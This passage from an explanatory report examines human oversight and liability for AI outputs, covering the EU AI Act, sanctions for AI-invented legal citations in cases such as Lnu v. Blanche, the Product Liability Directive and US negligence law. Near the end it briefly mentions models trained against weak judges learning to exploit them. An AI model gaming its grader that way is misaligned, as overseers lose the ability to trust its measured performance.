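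The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertised cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the association also said cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40% to 50%. The two time estimates may measure different things. The advertised figures predate the launch, so they can't describe completed cases.

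Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued an award by March 2026. These figures don't measure how many errors the arbitrators catch. The association could measure this by planting errors in draft awards for closed cases, or by having a second arbitrator decide some cases without seeing the draft. The share of drafts that arbitrators change would be much less informative, because a low figure could mean good drafts or careless review.

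### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system or to override its output, and stop it safely. The system must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

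The high-risk category includes systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution. It would probably include a system like the AI Arbitrator if parties used it in the EU. A lawyer's own research tool usually wouldn't be included. Road vehicles come under separate EU approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

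These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes the legal uses. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A developer could provide a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and reviewers might still miss two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors who checked patient messages did. A court that buys such a system would have to test its own reviewers to learn how many errors they miss.

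## Who is liable for a wrong output

When a reviewer misses an error that harms somebody, liability could fall on the company that made the base model, the firm that fine-tuned it, the seller, or the professional who relied on the output. In legal work, courts have so far mostly punished the professional. Makers and sellers are more likely to be held liable when an output injures someone than when it only costs money, so they face more liability for a driving model than for one used in legal work.

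### The lawyer's duty to verify

The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024 to explain how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Much of it concerns competence, client confidentiality and what to tell the client, according to the National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, notes that how much checking lawyers should do under the opinion depends on the tool and the task.

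In one of the opinion's examples, a lawyer uses a tool to summarise a large set of contracts. If the lawyer checks the tool's summaries of a smaller sample and finds them accurate, the lawyer need not read every contract. The opinion sets no sample size. By the rule of three, a tool that makes no errors on a sample of 30 contracts could still have an error rate of about 10%.

The leading English judgment, the High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), is stricter about legal research. Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them to advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work.

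In one of the two disputes before the court, a barrister acting for a man who needed housing cited a case that does not exist. Its reference number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the council had to house the man while it reviewed its decision, but the statute only allows the council to do so. A program that looked up the citations would have caught the invented case but missed the error about the statute, because the cited section is real.

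English courts can make a costs order, refer the lawyer to a regulator or, in the worst cases, start contempt proceedings. Contempt carries up to two years in prison. It requires that the lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough.

### Sanctions for false citations

The first widely known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that they had consciously avoided the truth and misled the court.

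The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such decisions. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States.

Most of these entries do not record a lawyer's punishment. Vaquill found that 885 of the American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers, of which only 116 recorded a professional sanction. Among the 158 entries with a meaningful dollar figure, the median was $3,000. The database can't be used to estimate how often filings contain false citations, because it covers only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Some of the growth may therefore come from courts checking more closely.

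Recent penalties range widely:

- On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases, as Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports. She had sent a federal court 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. The suspension also covered unrelated misconduct, so it doesn't show what the false citations alone would have cost her.
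- A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.
- In Mississippi, both sides of a fee dispute cited invented cases. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, Steptoe, a law firm, reports.

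### How the Ninth Circuit decided *Lnu v. Blanche*

In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disciplined two lawyers on 3 June 2026 over their briefs in an asylum case. Its order describes the duty in unusual detail.

Mike Singh Sethi signed the briefs and his colleague William Rounds argued the case, but their firm had law graduates who were not yet licensed write the legal arguments. No licensed lawyer had read the cases the briefs cited. The opening brief cited two cases that do not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed quotations to two real cases that do not contain them. The reply brief cited a real case for a point about translation errors, but that case concerned a late request to reopen proceedings. In their own brief, the government's lawyers did not flag the invented cases.

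Rounds noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" by substituting *Udo* and *Lai*, two real cases with similar names that did not support the points in the brief. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

The court held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false brief, whatever produced the error, and it did not punish the use of AI itself. By signing, a lawyer attests to having reviewed the filing and to being responsible for its accuracy. Sethi therefore couldn't excuse himself by pointing to the graduates who wrote the briefs or to the firm's policy against AI. The signer has to read every cited authority, because checking that a case exists and is roughly on topic is not enough.

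The judges considered real cases cited for the wrong point more dangerous in the long run than invented cases. These errors are harder to notice, and some are hard to distinguish from poor legal reasoning.

Each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and lost the right to practise before the court for six months. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing and certify that the citations in it exist. The court imposed a heavier punishment because of the false explanations and suggested that an early admission might have led to a lighter one. The Board of Immigration Appeals later extended Sethi's suspension to the immigration courts. In *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi*, Mullane (2026) rejected Sethi's argument that disclosure or verification requirements would be enough.

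Buying a tool from an established legal publisher does not reduce the duty either. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer drafted two briefs with Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, before the company launched its own Thomson model. He spent six hours adding to the first draft. The briefs cited real authorities, but three of the quotations did not appear in any of them. One brief also said the court had reversed a sentence increase that it had upheld. The court removed the lawyer, refused to pay him and referred him for possible discipline. His client, who was challenging a prison sentence, had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs.

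These penalties protect the courts but do not compensate clients. A client who loses money has to sue the lawyer for malpractice, which usually means proving that the lawyer was careless and that competent work would have led to a better result. Sethi's clients could hardly have proved the second part, because they won their appeal despite the briefs.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Thomson Reuters was not a party to *Farris*, so the court did not consider whether the company shared the blame. In the EU, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes software companies liable for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

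A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account how people will foreseeably use the product, its instructions, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control.

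The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. A pedestrian hit by a car can claim for injuries and lost wages, but a tenant or company that loses money by following a wrong legal memo can't claim.

This gap also limits the directive's ban on contract terms that exclude liability. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive would not help those customers, because they have lost only money.

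A separate AI liability directive might have helped some claimants by making claims under national negligence rules easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, the European Parliament split over whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that Act mostly regulates what companies must do before harm occurs, and it gives the person harmed no right to compensation.

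### What the injured person has to prove

A pedestrian can't inspect the model that drove the car, so a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also make the maker present the evidence in an understandable form.

The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

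- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

If technical complexity still makes the claim excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

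### Responsibility after fine-tuning

The Product Liability Directive assigns responsibility along the chain as follows:

| Party | Position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Maker of the base model | Liable if the model is a defective component that makes the final product defective, unless the fault lies in the final product's design |
| Firm that fine-tunes the model and sells it under its own name | Liable as the manufacturer |
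| Distributor | Liable mainly if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Professional user | Liable only under other laws, unless it built the system for its own use |
| Injured person | May receive less if partly at fault |

The injured person can claim the full amount from any liable company, which can then seek reimbursement from the others. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It is less clear whether the exemption covers model weights that a company gives away to promote its paid services.

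A firm that substantially modifies another company's product also counts as a manufacturer. It can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. Proving this would be difficult if fine-tuning adjusted parameters throughout the model. Running the original and fine-tuned versions on the same inputs would give some evidence, because a fault that appears only in the fine-tuned version probably came from the fine-tuning.

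The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the "provider". Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Most fine-tuning takes far less. Thomson Reuters' final training run cost under $450,000 and probably stayed below this limit, since training a base model of that size from scratch normally costs millions.

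If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. For models outside the most powerful class, that threshold is 10²³ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²², which a much smaller project could exceed.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The amount of computing doesn't matter, so a firm that adapted a general chatbot to help judges apply the law would take on a provider's duties even if it had done very little training.

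### Negligence and product claims in the United States

American law has no single equivalent of the directive, so most claims rest on state law. An injured person can sue for negligence, for a defective product, or both. A defendant is negligent if it failed to take reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula, in which B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss:

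negligent if B < P × L

The earlier rule for deciding when a review is worth its cost is similar, but also accounts for reviewers who miss errors. A firm that skipped a review worth its cost would therefore look careless. Courts seldom make this calculation explicitly, but a firm that has measured its error rate has supplied one of the numbers needed for it.

A product liability claim can rest on a bad design or an inadequate warning, but courts have not settled whether a language model counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app, but not over the ideas expressed in it. American courts generally reject product claims for purely financial loss, so a client who loses money because of a bad memo usually has to rely on contract or malpractice law.

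Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" covers firms that fine-tune models. Defendants can still argue that the output did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was also at fault.

In August 2025, a Miami jury divided fault between a driver and Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone, and his car ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, not a language model, but the dispute was about a person who failed to supervise a machine that needed it. The jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla responsible for about $43 million,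 and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

Under the EU directive, the victim's family could have claimed full compensation from the manufacturer if they had proved a defect. The driver's mistake would not have reduced the amount, although the manufacturer might have recovered part of it from him afterwards.

### How validation records enter a case

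Test results can help either side in a lawsuit. Suppose a firm trains a driving model with RFT, and a car using the model hits a pedestrian. The car's logs may show what the cameras recorded, which path the model chose and whether a runtime guard intervened. The firm's test records would show what it knew before release. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, open-loop training improved AutoVLA's open-loop results, but its collision rate in closed-loop tests more than doubled. A firm that released such a model because of its open-loop results would struggle to defend the decision.

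The directive excuses a maker if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a firm can't use its own failure to look as a defence. If a firm trained a model against a weak judge and never checked it against stronger judges or experts, a claimant could argue that the defect was discoverable, citing published evidence that training exploits weak judges and OpenAI's warning to customers about it.

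Ignored warnings are especially harmful to a defendant because they can help justify punitive damages in the United States. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The National Transportation Safety Board had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions. In a law firm, the equivalent might be failing to investigate repeated complaints about missing authorities.

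This gives companies a reason not to measure their errors. The directive requires defendants to disclose only evidence they have, so a developer that has never compared its grader's marks with lawyers' marks has no embarrassing figure to disclose. The AI Act should partly fix this from December 2027, when providers of the high-risk systems it lists will have to keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and state their systems' accuracy. If a provider breaks one of these rules, an injured person could ask the court to presume that the system was defective, but would first have to show that the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered.

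Validation also matters when a party offers a model's output as evidence, such as an AI reconstruction of a crash. In American federal courts, an expert witness's method must be reliable, and judges often consider its known error rate. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the same standard to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. On the normal rulemaking calendar, it could not take effect before December 2027, so judges must still apply the existing rules.

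### Should the reviewer bear the loss?

It makes sense to hold the reviewing professional responsible. A lawyer chooses whether to rely on the tool, knows the client's case and is usually the last person who can stop a false statement from reaching a court. Reading the cited cases would have exposed the errors in *Lnu* and *Farris*. If lawyers could delegate the duty to check, everyone involved could blame someone else.

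The main objection to holding reviewers liable is that they can't catch every error. In the patient-message study, doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors, and when an output omits a legal authority, there is nothing on the page to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Sellers also promote their tools as time-savers, but a lawyer who redid the research to look for omissions would lose most of the time saved.

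Putting the whole loss on the reviewer also weakens the seller's incentive to improve the model. If a lawyer who reviews the model's output has to pay for every error that reaches a client, the seller benefits from reducing errors only if buyers can see the improvement and will pay for it. Buyers often can't see it because independent tests are slow to appear. But if the seller had to pay for every error, the lawyer would have less reason to check the output.

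Assigning each loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it would make more sense. Lawyers should answer for errors they would have found by reading the cited source. The model's developer should answer for undisclosed faults that its validation found or should have found. Either could be liable for omissions, depending on what the developer disclosed. If it discloses that one memo in ten misses a controlling case, a lawyer who skips the extra research accepts a known risk. Without that figure, a lawyer can't judge how much research to redo.
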